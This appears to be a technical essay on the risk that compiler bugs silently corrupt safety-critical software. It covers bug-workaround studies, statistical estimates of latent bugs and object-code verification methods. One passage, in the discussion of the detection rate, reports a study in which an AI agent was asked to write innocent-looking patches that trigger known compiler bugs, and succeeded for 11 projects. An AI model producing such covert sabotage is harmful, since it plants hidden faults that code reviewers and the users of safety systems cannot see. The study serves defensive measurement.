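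Some of the projects were as large as the Linux kernel, and others had only a few followers. About four in five of the bugs appeared in only one commit. Compiler developers had fixed fewer than half of them, and the fixes often took months or years. Most of the fixed bugs in GCC's C component took more than 2,500 days to fix. One extreme case, a 2005 complaint about excessive warnings, was fixed in 2022. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much compiler developers neglect bugs, because the unfixed reports include some they had rejected. Programmers and compiler developers often disagree about what counts as a bug, especially where undefined behaviour is involved.

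Most projects therefore changed their own code to avoid the bug. The typical change was around 10 lines for GCC bugs and 20 for LLVM bugs. The largest change was in XNNPACK, a Google library for neural networks, whose developers edited 343 files to avoid one faulty GCC function.

Many of these bugs were not miscompilations. He and Zhong, in *From Bug Reports to Workarounds*, went through 219 commits by hand and classified the bugs they mentioned:

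| Symptom | Share of commits |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing warnings | 29% |
| Compiler rejects a valid program | 29% |
| Wrong code | 23% |
| Compiler crashes | 11% |

Some bugs fall into more than one category, and rarer symptoms make up the rest. In about half of the commits, the developers rewrote the code that triggered the bug. In 15% they turned off a warning, in 6% they blocked builds with certain compiler versions, and in 5% they disabled an optimisation.

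A few of the cases are close to safety-critical work. One came from QUICKSILVER, firmware for flight controllers. Its developers had asked GCC to pack the fields of a structure without gaps, which can put an integer at an address that some processors cannot read directly. In the bug report's example, a program that read such an integer through a pointer worked on one system and failed on another. GCC's developers filed the report under wrong code, but also agreed that the compiler should have warned about the pointer. A project that counted its miscompilations would have to decide whether to include such a case.

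In another case, GCC sometimes reported an overflow that had not happened when a program added two 32-bit numbers. The bug affected builds of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, for IBM's s390x mainframe processors. The glibc developers made the build stop with an error on the affected GCC versions. The same check is a sensible precaution for any safety project because it prevents accidental use of the wrong compiler.

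Zhong's method cannot determine how many projects were never affected, so it cannot give a rate. It also counts only bugs that somebody noticed and understood well enough to link to a report. He and Zhong found no commits about bugs that make the compiler accept invalid programs, although such bugs make up 4.4% of GCC's reports. They attribute this to programmers assuming their code is valid and not noticing the bug. Silent miscompilations are probably under-represented for a similar reason.

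### How far this reaches into safety-critical software

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for embedded or safety-critical software. The existing results come from desktop and server packages, blockchain programs and open-source projects, and for several reasons they may not apply to a brake controller.

These studies all count only known bugs. The Debian study also included only bugs whose fixes the researchers could isolate, and it left out those that appear only on unusual processors or above `-O2`. That was reasonable for Debian, where such bugs would seldom matter, but they may matter most to a team whose product runs on an unusual processor. Bugs that nobody has found could also behave differently from those in the samples. For instance, a study of known Solidity bugs would have missed all the miscompilations that Shastry later found.

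The experiments also tested one bug at a time, whereas a real compiler contains many. In the SQLite experiment, the test that failed because of one bug also failed with four other compiler versions in the sample, because each contained that bug as well as the one under study. Each bug may have a small effect on a given program, but a team is exposed to every bug in the compiler it chooses.

Ordinary test suites are also weak at detecting miscompilation. The team could measure coverage for 39 of the Debian packages. The median test suite ran 47% of the statements and the worst ran 2%, and about 13% of the test runs crashed before producing a result. An unknown number of the 705 builds with changed binaries therefore contained wrong code that no test reached. The SQLite result is somewhat reassuring, because far better tests found no errors in SQLite itself.

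Safety-critical software is usually tested more thoroughly than most Debian packages, so its tests should catch more of the errors that occur. An aerospace team's tests would very probably have caught the zsh bug, because any test with a valid option would have failed. They could more easily miss the misplaced division, which causes trouble only when a loop runs zero times and the divisor is also zero. Marcozzi and colleagues found that miscompilations seldom matter to ordinary programs, but they consider intensive random testing of the compiler "a fundamental requirement" where a single bug could kill people.

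The processor also matters. The Debian study covered only x86, the family of processors in most desktop computers and servers, and compilers for x86 are the most tested on real code. According to Red Hat's *testing gcc in the wild* (2016), developers rebuild every package in Fedora, another Linux system, with each new GCC before its release, but have the resources to do so only for x86. These rebuilds do find miscompilations, such as one in the audio-compression package flac, which the Fedora Project's tally of problems with GCC 15 lists under wrong code. Compilers for rarer processors get no comparable testing. But a small processor can avoid some bugs altogether, as SP1 did when it lacked vector instructions. The rate on an embedded target could therefore be higher or lower than on x86.

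Vendor compilers add to the uncertainty, because the explanation that common code no longer triggers bugs applies only to widely used compilers. Marcozzi and colleagues warn that bugs in a less mature compiler may have more impact.

Embedded code also relies more on the parts of C that compilers handle badly, such as volatile variables and, according to *Safe From Compiler Bugs?*, bitfields, which pack several small values into one word. Programs that control hardware use both all the time. Coding standards such as MISRA C, a restricted version of C for safety-critical work, limit the use of some risky features, but these programs can hardly avoid them.

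Much control software comes from generators that turn diagrams into source code, repeating a small number of patterns thousands of times. If the compiler translates those patterns correctly, most of the program is safe from miscompilation, but an error in one pattern may appear in every copy. An average such as one changed function in a thousand would be misleading in either case. However, the repetition gives the project's tests more chances to expose the error.

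Safety projects still have to assess their compilers' known bugs, but BUGSENG's *Help! Are compiler defects bugging my code?* (2021) notes that it is far from obvious which ones a given project triggers. Teams in the car industry usually start with the vendor's description of each bug and search their code for the constructs it mentions. TASKING's *Managing Compiler Errata* warns that even the engineer who fixes a bug may be unable to describe every construct that triggers it. The Debian researchers had the same trouble writing exact conditions for their warnings.

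Their second stage offers a better method. A vendor can build two versions of its compiler that differ only in one fix, and the customer can compile the product with both. If the binaries are identical, the bug does not affect that product on any input, and nobody has to understand what triggers it. If they differ, the engineers have a short list of functions to examine. Most pairs of binaries would probably be identical, as they were in 95% of the Debian builds and 81% of the Rust pairs. A vendor that did this routinely across its customers' products would also produce the missing data on how often known compiler bugs change safety-critical code.

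## Estimating a miscompilation rate

Experiments with known bugs show how often those bugs change existing programs, but a manufacturer needs to know the chance that the compiler has put a harmful, undetected error into one particular product. Estimating that chance from the experiments requires several factors, some of which engineers can measure much better than others.

### Rate of what

Published rates use different units, and nobody can convert one into another without extra information.

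| Unit | Example | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | LLVM's developers fixed 124 miscompilations that could affect Rust in 26 months | Whether any of them affects a given program |
| Compilation | GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled 0.0054% of Csmith's random programs | How real programs differ from random ones |
| Function | An average known bug changed about one in a thousand Debian functions | Whether the change did any harm |
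| Hour of operation | Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | Which errors the program contains |

Failure rates for physical parts are a poor guide to the risk from miscompilation. If one pressure sensor in a thousand is faulty, a batch of 10,000 cars with one sensor each contains about ten faulty sensors. But all 10,000 cars get the same object code. If one brake program in a thousand contains a harmful miscompilation, the manufacturer has a 99.9% chance of no affected cars and a 0.1% chance of 10,000. The average is ten affected cars in both cases. Engineers call errors like miscompilation systematic. Redundancy does not protect against them, because three computers that run the same object code and vote on the result will all produce the same wrong answer.

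An hourly failure rate can still make sense for software. Butler and Finelli (1993) note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either right or wrong and does not wear out. But its inputs come from an unpredictable world, so it fails at irregular times, much as hardware does. A miscompiled program's hourly failure rate is the rate at which it receives inputs that expose the error.

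### Four factors

The most useful quantity for a manufacturer is H, the expected number of harmful miscompilations that remain in a program at release:

H = N × q × r × (1 − d)

- N is the number of latent miscompilation bugs in the compiler version that can occur with the project's options and processor.
- q is the chance that one of these bugs alters the program's object code.
- r is the chance that the altered code misbehaves in service.
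- d is the chance that the project's own verification catches the error before release.

Suppose a compiler has 100 such bugs, each with a 5% chance of altering the program. Suppose also that 2% of the alterations would cause trouble in service, and that testing catches 90% of those. H is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.01. When H is this small, it nearly equals the probability that the product contains a harmful miscompilation, which is about 1% here.

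Nobody can count the number of latent bugs, N, directly, but we can estimate it from the rate of repairs. Little's law, from queueing theory, states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. LLVM's developers repair nearly five relevant miscompilations a month. If new ones arrive at the same rate and remain for two years on average, LLVM contains about 115 at any time. If they remain for six months, it contains about 29. Both lifetimes are guesses, and the method leaves out bugs that nobody ever finds. A team that stays on one old compiler version can get a firm minimum for N by counting the miscompilations later discovered in that version.

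The chance that a compiler bug alters a program's compiled code, **q**, is the easiest factor to measure, because a team can compile the program with and without the bug's fix and compare the results. It was 5% for the Debian builds and 17% for the Rust programs that Tan and colleagues compiled for SP1. The 17% combines two very different rates. LLVM bugs altered the code in 24 of 403 pairs of a program and a bug (6%), while rustc bugs did so in 72 of 149 (48%). Only three of the 33 LLVM bugs altered any program, and one of them altered all 13.

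The results behind the Debian average are just as uneven. A 2020 post on Derek Jones's blog, Shape of Code, lists the changed builds by the method that found each bug. The ten bugs from Csmith changed 318 builds, about 10% of the total for those bugs, while the two from YARPGen changed none, so averages like these are a rough guide to any single bug or product. Coding rules may lower q, but *Safe From Compiler Bugs?* argues that they will not bring it to zero.

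**The chance of misbehaviour, r,** can be estimated from the 705 Debian builds with changed binaries, two of which (0.3%) failed a test that the correct build passed. The true value could be higher, since many of the test suites were poor, or lower for a product that uses only a few of a program's functions. A compiler fix often alters correct code along with faulty code, so r has to use the same definition of "altered" as q. A team that takes q from binary comparisons and r from miscompilations confirmed by hand will overestimate H.

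No study described so far measured d, the chance of detection, for a safety-critical project. A manufacturer could estimate it by planting miscompilations in a copy of its product and counting how many its normal verification finds. Tan and colleagues have shown a way to produce them. To study malicious contributors, they gave an AI agent 20 SP1 projects and asked for innocent-looking patches that would trigger known compiler bugs. The agent succeeded for 12 of the 366 combinations of project and bug it tried, covering 11 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Errors planted this way would probably make d look too high, because the agent keeps only patches for which it can find a failing input, and because in eight of the 12 cases the program failed outright, which is easier to notice than a wrong result.

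The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the factors are unrelated, but r and d are closely related. An error that appears on ordinary inputs is likely to cause trouble in service and also to make a test fail, while an error that appears on one rare input may escape the tests and stay hidden in service for years. The d in the formula therefore has to be an average weighted by r, which gives more weight to errors that are easier to trigger. It is the share of the miscompilations causing trouble in service that testing would have caught.

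### A worked example and the rule of three

In the SP1 results, none of the 552 pairs that built, including the 96 with altered instructions, gave a different output on the inputs that the team tried. This does not show that r is zero, because a small risk can easily produce no failures in a small sample.

The standard way to allow for this is to ask how large the risk could be without making the clean result surprising. Let p be the chance that a bug changes a program's output, which is q × r as measured on the inputs tried. If the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no change in n pairs is

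(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually reject values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 552 pairs, this "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of 3/552, or about 0.5%.

The pairs are not independent, though. The 13 programs come from only ten projects, and programs in the same project share code. The most cautious assumption is that all the pairs in a project have the same outcome, which leaves ten trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 exactly gives an upper bound of 26%.

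The 0.5% and 26% bounds differ partly because they use different units. Read as a statement about projects, the 26% bound limits the chance that at least one of the 48 bugs would change the output of another, similar project. The 0.5% bound applies to one bug, and 48 bugs at 0.54% each also add up to 26%. For a compiler with exactly these 48 bugs, a manufacturer therefore gets about the same answer from either method. The methods differ when extrapolated to more bugs, because the ten projects give no information about whether a 49th bug would behave like the others.

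Extrapolating anyway, with 0.5% for q × r, shows how H depends on the two factors that nobody has measured:

| | No errors caught (d = 0) | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N = 10** | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| **N = 100** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **N = 1,000** | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% reduces undetected miscompilations as much as removing nine tenths of the compiler's bugs would. This is a strong argument for funding tests that run the final object code.

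These figures are upper bounds, and they are high in large part because the study was small. Even if the true risk were zero, 552 clean pairs would give a bound of 0.5%. The Debian study had two test failures in 13,826 builds, a rate of 0.014%, with an upper bound of about 0.05% if the builds were independent. With the 0.014% rate, 100 bugs and 90% detection give an H of about 0.0014 instead of 0.05. The manufacturer's estimate therefore ranges from about one product in 700 to one in 20, depending on which study it uses. This range does not account for differences between the studied programs and the manufacturer's own.

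### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

N includes bugs that no tool or user has reported. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of its animals, and their methods also work for software testing.

Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 20/1,000, or 2%. The general formula is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the size of the catch. The estimator uses species seen once as a guide to species not yet seen because both are rare.

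Böhme (2018) applied this method to fuzzing in *STADS*. The program tested was libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and a "species" was a distinct path through its code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After a day, the estimate was about ten times lower.

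The Chao1 estimator goes further and estimates how many species are still missing:

missing species ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, with 447 paths seen once and 70 seen twice, this gives about 1,430 missing paths. After a day, with 95 and 42, it gives about 107. But the fuzzer went on to find roughly 300 more paths in the following six days, so the first estimate was much too high and the second much too low. These are errors in a case where researchers could check the answer, which they cannot do for a compiler's latent bugs.

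A tester can apply the method to a compiler by treating each random program as one animal and each distinct bug as a species. If 100,000 programs exposed 12 bugs, five of them once and three of them twice, the estimated chance that the next program would expose a new bug is 5 in 100,000. Chao1 gives an estimate of about four more bugs that the generator could expose. If no program exposes a bug, f₁ is zero and the tester uses the rule of three instead. Regehr ran about 200,000 new Csmith programs through the repaired Claude-written C compiler and found no miscompilation, so by this rule the chance that the compiler would miscompile another Csmith program is below about 0.0015%.

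These estimates assume that the samples are independent draws from a fixed population. AFL, the fuzzer in Böhme's study, violates this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier successes, and its progress can jump unexpectedly. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%. Csmith fits the assumption better because it generates each program independently. The estimates also require testers to tell whether two failures have the same cause, which often takes a compiler developer.

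The estimates hold only for programs that the generator can write, which is their most serious limit. For example, clean runs with the 2011 version of Csmith are no evidence about floating-point arithmetic, which it never generated. Even so, such an estimate would improve on the usual certificate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that certification companies set a maximum residual risk and that certificates state the conditions under which it holds. A compiler's certificate could then give the generator, the options, the processor and an upper bound on the miscompilation rate.

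Capture–recapture estimates a total from two separate searches. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them and later takes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of the lake's fish. For compilers, suppose one tool finds 60 bugs and another finds 50, with six in common. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 6, or 500 bugs, of which the two tools together have found 104.

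The method assumes that the two searches are independent, that every bug is equally easy to find and that the population of bugs does not change between searches. None of these assumptions holds for compilers. The estimate is too low if both tools favour the same easy bugs, because the overlap is then too large, and too high if they explore different parts of the language. Developers also repair bugs between searches. Data on rediscovered bugs would still be useful. For example, users independently rediscovered about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen found, which suggests that users' reports cover only a small part of what random testing can reach, but this figure does not give a reliable total.

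### Why failure-free hours are not enough

For modest reliability targets, a manufacturer can avoid all these estimates by running the finished product for a long time, because any harmful miscompilation would show up along with every other software error. This does not work for the most demanding targets.

Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if one critical system on each aircraft fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

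Testing cannot practically demonstrate this figure, however. The rule of three applies to hours as well as to pairs of programs and bugs, so a team needs three billion failure-free hours to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

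Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After t hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. A thousand hours of failure-free flight tests therefore support little more than even odds that the next thousand will be failure-free.

Fixing bugs as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Frequent errors show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

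A miscompilation of that kind would be nearly impossible to find by testing, yet its failure rate would exceed the aviation limit. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 20 times the limit. If the product has a one in 200 chance of containing such an error, the average rate is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the limit. However, no aircraft type would have that average rate. Most would have no such error, and one in 200 would exceed the limit on every flight.

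Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. An emergency shutdown system may have to respond only once a year, but a test rig can simulate thousands of emergencies in a day. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 30,000 simulated demands without failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini add that cheap computing has made such simulation far more practical, and that the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and its expected answers are correct. To catch miscompilations, the simulation must also run the product's own object code.

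DO-178C does not require this kind of evidence. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing alone cannot support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but engineers usually have other evidence from reviewing and analysing the code, and perhaps from comparing binaries from two compilers. Bayesian statistics combines their confidence from this earlier work, called a prior, with test results. However, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly do that.

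Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method that needs only part of a prior. The assessor states the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. For a compiler, the most natural belief to state is the probability θ that the program contains no harmful miscompilation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that good development practice supports this kind of belief, because it makes a program more likely to be free of faults but does not establish a particular failure rate.

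Suppose the program has run for k hours without a failure, and the assessor wants the chance of a failure in the next m hours. If the program does contain an error, let x be its chance of failing in any hour. The chance of a failure is then

(1 − θ)(1 − x)ᵏ [1 − (1 − x)ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ᵏ]

The assessor does not know x and therefore uses whichever value makes the result largest. It is neither very high nor very low. An error with a high failure rate would have shown itself in the first k hours, and one with a tiny rate probably will not do so in the next m. When m equals k, the worst value is about 0.7 failures in k hours, and the results are as follows:

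| Confidence that there is no harmful error (θ) | Greatest chance of failure in the next k hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

An observer who starts with no opinion estimates 50% for the same period. Any justified confidence that the program has no error changes this estimate substantially.

The model with N, q, r and d can supply that confidence. If H is 0.05, then θ is about 95%. If the fleet has also flown a million hours without a failure, the chance that a miscompilation causes one in the next million hours is at most 1.3%. The aviation target allows 0.1% over that period, which requires a θ of about 99.6%, or an H of 0.004. With 100 latent bugs and the 0.5% bound for q × r, the project's verification would have to catch more than 99% of harmful miscompilations. That is demanding but not absurd, and a team could plant errors to measure the share it catches,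 whereas no one could fly three billion hours.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for assessors who can state more about the failure rate, for instance that it has a 70% chance of being below one value and a 95% chance of being below another. When no failures have been observed, the worst prior puts all the probability of each range on one point, as close as possible to a single critical failure rate. Nobody would hold such a belief, but it is the worst one that fits the assessor's statements, so the result is conservative for anyone who accepts them.

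The method is conservative only about the prior. It normally assumes that failures are independent from one demand to the next, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect. Flights repeat the same routes and manoeuvres, so if the first thousand flights did not trigger an error, similar flights may never trigger it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes versions of the method that drop the assumption. No version can correct for an exaggerated θ, and a compiler's certificate alone does not justify setting θ to 99%.

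### When a record of use applies to a new program

Manufacturers sometimes claim that a component is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is more than the 30 million hours needed at 95% confidence, but they reject the claim because the calculation holds only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones and if users noticed every failure.

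They insist on "exactly" because of cases such as a hidden maintenance mode. Some critical software enters this mode on a special combination of inputs and stops doing its normal job. The service record contains no such combination, so it looks perfect. If the new application sometimes produces the combination, the software will sometimes fail, even though the old and new inputs are otherwise identical.

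Past operating hours count in full as evidence for a compiler if the new product contains the same object code and uses it in the same way. They also count if engineers rebuild the same source with the same compiler and get an identical binary. If the source code is new, past hours provide little evidence, because one program is a single sample of the compiler's work, however long it runs.

The relevant count is then the number of different programs. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we start from no prior opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a compiler has produced 20 programs without a harmful miscompilation, the chance that the next will also be free of one is about 95%. To reach the 99.6% in the example above, the manufacturer would need about 250 such programs.

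Those programs would have to resemble the new one, but Littlewood and Strigini see no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. A supplier that generates hundreds of controllers from the same library of diagrams, with the same compiler version, options and processor, could come close to meeting this condition, but a customer who knows only how many hours a vendor's compiler has been "in use" cannot.

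## Checking the compiled program instead of trusting the compiler

A manufacturer that cannot count its compiler's latent bugs can still raise d, the share of harmful miscompilations that its own verification catches, by checking the object code of each product, whichever compiler produced it. The available checks differ in which errors they can find and how much work the team must repeat for every release.

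### Tracing object code back to the source

Level A aviation projects have to find any object code that the compiler added and show that it is correct. Most do this by studying sample programs. In a study that AdaCore published, engineers worked through the Ada reference manual, writing a small program for every feature that the project's coding rules allowed. The 344 samples included 11 that combined several features. The engineers compiled each one with the project's options, including `-O1`, and searched the assembly code for jumps and calls with no counterpart in the source.

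The study found that the compiler can add code that is easy to overlook. Assigning or comparing large records can produce calls to the C library routines `memcpy` and `memcmp`, which then need certification evidence of their own. Shifting an 8-bit number adds a branch for shifts of eight places or more. The study compiled with Ada's run-time checks switched off, so no array-bound checks appeared. A team that keeps those checks would need a different study.

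One of the samples is a function with a single statement, `return A rem B;`, which returns the remainder when A is divided by B. The compiler translated it into eight instructions that work as follows:

1. Compare B with −1, and jump to step 3 if they are equal.
2. Divide A by B, multiply the quotient by B, subtract the product from A and return the result.
3. Return 0.

The object code contains a branch that is not in the source. The compiler added it because dividing the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a number one larger than the largest 32-bit integer. A single test, such as 83 rem 13, covers the source completely but runs only six of the eight object-code instructions.

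AdaCore's engineers therefore treated the added branch as a separate small piece of software. They wrote four requirements for it and six tests, including 83 rem −1 and the smallest integer rem −1, both of which should give 0. All six tests passed, and together they ran every instruction. The engineers also read the code to check that they understood it. They did the same for 48 patterns of added code in total and found no errors.

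The same operator can also compile without a branch. When the engineers declared the operands as positive numbers, B could not be −1, so the compiler left out the comparison. Because the object code depends on the types around a construct as well as on the construct itself, it is hard to know when a set of samples is complete.

### Why samples are not enough

Optimisation makes this problem worse. In *source code to object code tracetability*, a thread on a GCC mailing list, an engineer asked for a full list of constructs to study at `-O2`, and wondered whether an `if` followed by a loop needed its own sample. Someone replied that some constructs disappear from the object code at that level because the program never uses their results.

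AdaCore found no new kinds of added code in its 11 combined samples, which is mildly reassuring at `-O1`, but a real program contains far more combinations. Morton adds that once the software is finished, a team has to confirm that the samples represented it.

The alternative is to examine the whole program with a tool. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015), in *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, describe one called RTT-STO, which they developed for the verification of an Airbus avionic control system. The certification authorities accepted the associated workflow for Level A. Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016) describes four analyses of C code and its assembly:

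- The branching analysis compares the control flow of the source and the object code, and reports branches that exist in only one of them.
- The library analysis finds hidden calls to library routines, such as those for 64-bit division.
- The allocation analysis checks that the space the object code reserves for each variable matches the variable's declared type.
- The store analysis traces every write to memory back to a statement in the source.

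The store analysis covers an error that ordinary tests are likely to miss. Suppose a miscompiled routine calculates the correct brake pressure but also overwrites an unrelated variable. A test of that routine checks the pressure and passes, because tests rarely check the rest of memory. The damage appears later, in a different part of the program.

RTT-STO reports a failure whenever it cannot establish that an item is correct, and engineers then have to examine that item. Verified Systems International, which sells the tool, says it automatically proves more than 90% of memory accesses correct on typical projects. If a program has 20,000 memory accesses, engineers may have to examine up to 2,000 of them. That is a lot of work, but the tool and the engineers together cover the whole program, while a study of samples leaves most of the object code unread.

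These analyses compare structure and memory use, but not arithmetic. An error like the wrong remainder in the SQLite experiment can leave every branch, call and memory write in the right place, so finding it takes a test or a proof.

### Running the tests on the real executable

Requirements-based tests are a good way to find wrong arithmetic if they run on the target processor and use the executable that will go into service. They catch the compiler's errors as well as the programmer's, and structural coverage shows where more tests are needed.

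Tests that cover all the source code may not cover all the object code. In an example on LDRA's *object code verification* page, one call covers all of a C function's source but leaves some of its object code unexercised, even with optimisation turned off. Rapita Systems points out that tests can also cover all the object code without covering every case in the source, because an optimiser can merge parts of the source.

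Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, work through a short example:

```c
if ((a == 0) && (b == 0)) act();
```

At `-O0`, the compiler produces a comparison and a branch for each condition. At `-O3`, Clang combines `a` and `b` with a bitwise "or", which gives 0 only if both are 0, and uses a single branch. Two tests, one with both variables at 0 and one with only `b` changed to 1, cover both directions of that branch, but neither sets `a` to a nonzero value. GCC's coverage report lists four condition outcomes for this line at `-O0` but only two at `-O1` and above, with no warning that the optimiser merged the conditions.

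A team can avoid this by measuring coverage on a build with less optimisation, but the coverage result then applies to a program that will never go into service. The team should at least repeat the same tests on the release build and check the results against the requirements. It can also restrict the optimiser. *Optimizing compilation with preservation of structural code coverage metrics* identifies which optimisations preserve each coverage measure, and reports that using only those in GCC reduces performance only slightly. Weiss and Schulz propose changing the source before compilation so that each condition keeps its own branch. Their employer, Accemic Technologies, has applied for a patent on that method.

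Even full coverage of the object code can miss an error that appears only for certain values. AdaCore's study contains a good example, the code for Ada's `mod` operator, which resembles `rem` except that the result of A `mod` B takes the sign of B. If A is negative and B is positive, the object code adds 1 to A, divides by B, rounding towards zero, and subtracts 1 from the quotient. It then multiplies by B and subtracts the product from A. For −83 `mod` 13, −82/13 rounds to −6, subtracting 1 gives −7, and the result is −83 + 91 = 8, which is correct. If the compiler omitted the first step, this test would still give 8, but −78 `mod` 13 would give 13 instead of 0.

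Now suppose a compiler bug removed the step that adds 1. For −83 mod 13, the quotient would still round to −6 and the result would still be 8. AdaCore's six tests for `mod` would together run every remaining instruction, and all six would pass. But −26 mod 13 would give 13 instead of 0. Adding 1 matters only when B divides A exactly, and none of the tests covers that case.

The real object code includes the step and is correct. AdaCore's written requirement for negative A and positive B is wrong for exact multiples. Its formula, y − (−x mod y), also gives 13 for −26 mod 13, which should be 0. A tester who used that requirement to work out the expected result for an exact multiple would have reported a bug in a correct compiler.

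Tests are also bad at catching errors that depend on timing, such as the atomic store that LLVM split, or on an unlikely coincidence, such as the division that LLVM moved out of a loop. Testing more boundary values improves a project's chances of finding such errors.

### Comparing two builds

A project can find some of the remaining errors through differential testing, which runs two builds of its own product on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Engineers do not have to work out the expected results, so the inputs can include hours of recorded sensor data or millions of random values.

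The simplest version uses one compiler at two optimisation levels, such as the release settings and `-O0`. This can expose errors in optimisation passes that differ between the two builds, but not an error that affects both equally, such as LLVM bug 3115, which appeared even without an optimisation switch. An unrelated second compiler gives better protection, since the Csmith team never saw two such compilers produce the same wrong result. However, there may be no second compiler for a rare processor.

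Some differences between the two builds are legitimate. C allows a compiler to combine a floating-point multiplication and addition into one operation with a single rounding, which can change the last digit of the result. For control software that uses a lot of floating-point arithmetic, the team therefore has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and it will miss any error smaller than that. The two builds may also evaluate function arguments in a different order. Other differences come from undefined behaviour in the source code, which a safety project needs to find and remove anyway.

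The comparison also covers only the inputs that the team tests. If a miscompilation gives a wrong answer for just one value of a 32-bit input, a million random values have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it.

### Proving one translation at a time

Translation validation can cover every input at once. Alive2, a free tool by Lopes, Regehr and others, does this for functions in LLVM's intermediate language. It takes a function P and its optimised version T and tries to establish that T *refines* P, which is the condition for a correct compilation, T(x) ⊆ P(x), for every input x.

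Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the test is refinement, not equality, because compilers often change what a program means in allowed ways. GCC made such a change when it replaced `(x+1) > x` with 1. The opposite replacement would fail the check because it would introduce an overflow into code that had none.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe how the tool carries out the check:

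1. It translates both functions into logical formulas, which also record where each function has undefined behaviour.
2. It builds a formula that is true only if some input x breaks refinement.
3. It passes this formula to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that none exist.
4. If no such values exist, the optimisation is correct for that function, within the tool's limits. If Z3 finds some, they are a counterexample that a developer can try out.

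A solver would find the counterexample x = 0 for the faulty LLVM optimisation that reduced `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3`. It searches all 2³² values of `x`, mostly by reasoning about groups of them instead of trying each one.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs, of which developers had fixed 28 when the paper appeared. Some bugs came from disagreement about what the intermediate language meant. For one combination of features, the documentation allowed at least five interpretations, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each pass could be correct by its own interpretation, but together they miscompiled real programs. The team had to persuade LLVM's developers to agree on a meaning before anyone could fix the code.

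The tool's limits matter a great deal for safety work:

- **Loops.** Alive2 checks a loop only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it misses errors that need more. A check of an optimisation that combines many iterations into one may need a limit as high as 64.
- **Time.** Multiplication, division and wide integers can make the formulas too hard for the solver to settle in the time available.
- **Memory.** If a program writes through a pointer, the checker may have to consider every object that the pointer could refer to. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model*, identify this as the main difficulty in checking memory optimisations.
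- **Language features.** The 2021 version did not support volatile variables, function pointers or exceptions. When an unsupported feature prevents a definite answer, Alive2 reports no error, so a team cannot treat the absence of an error as a proof.
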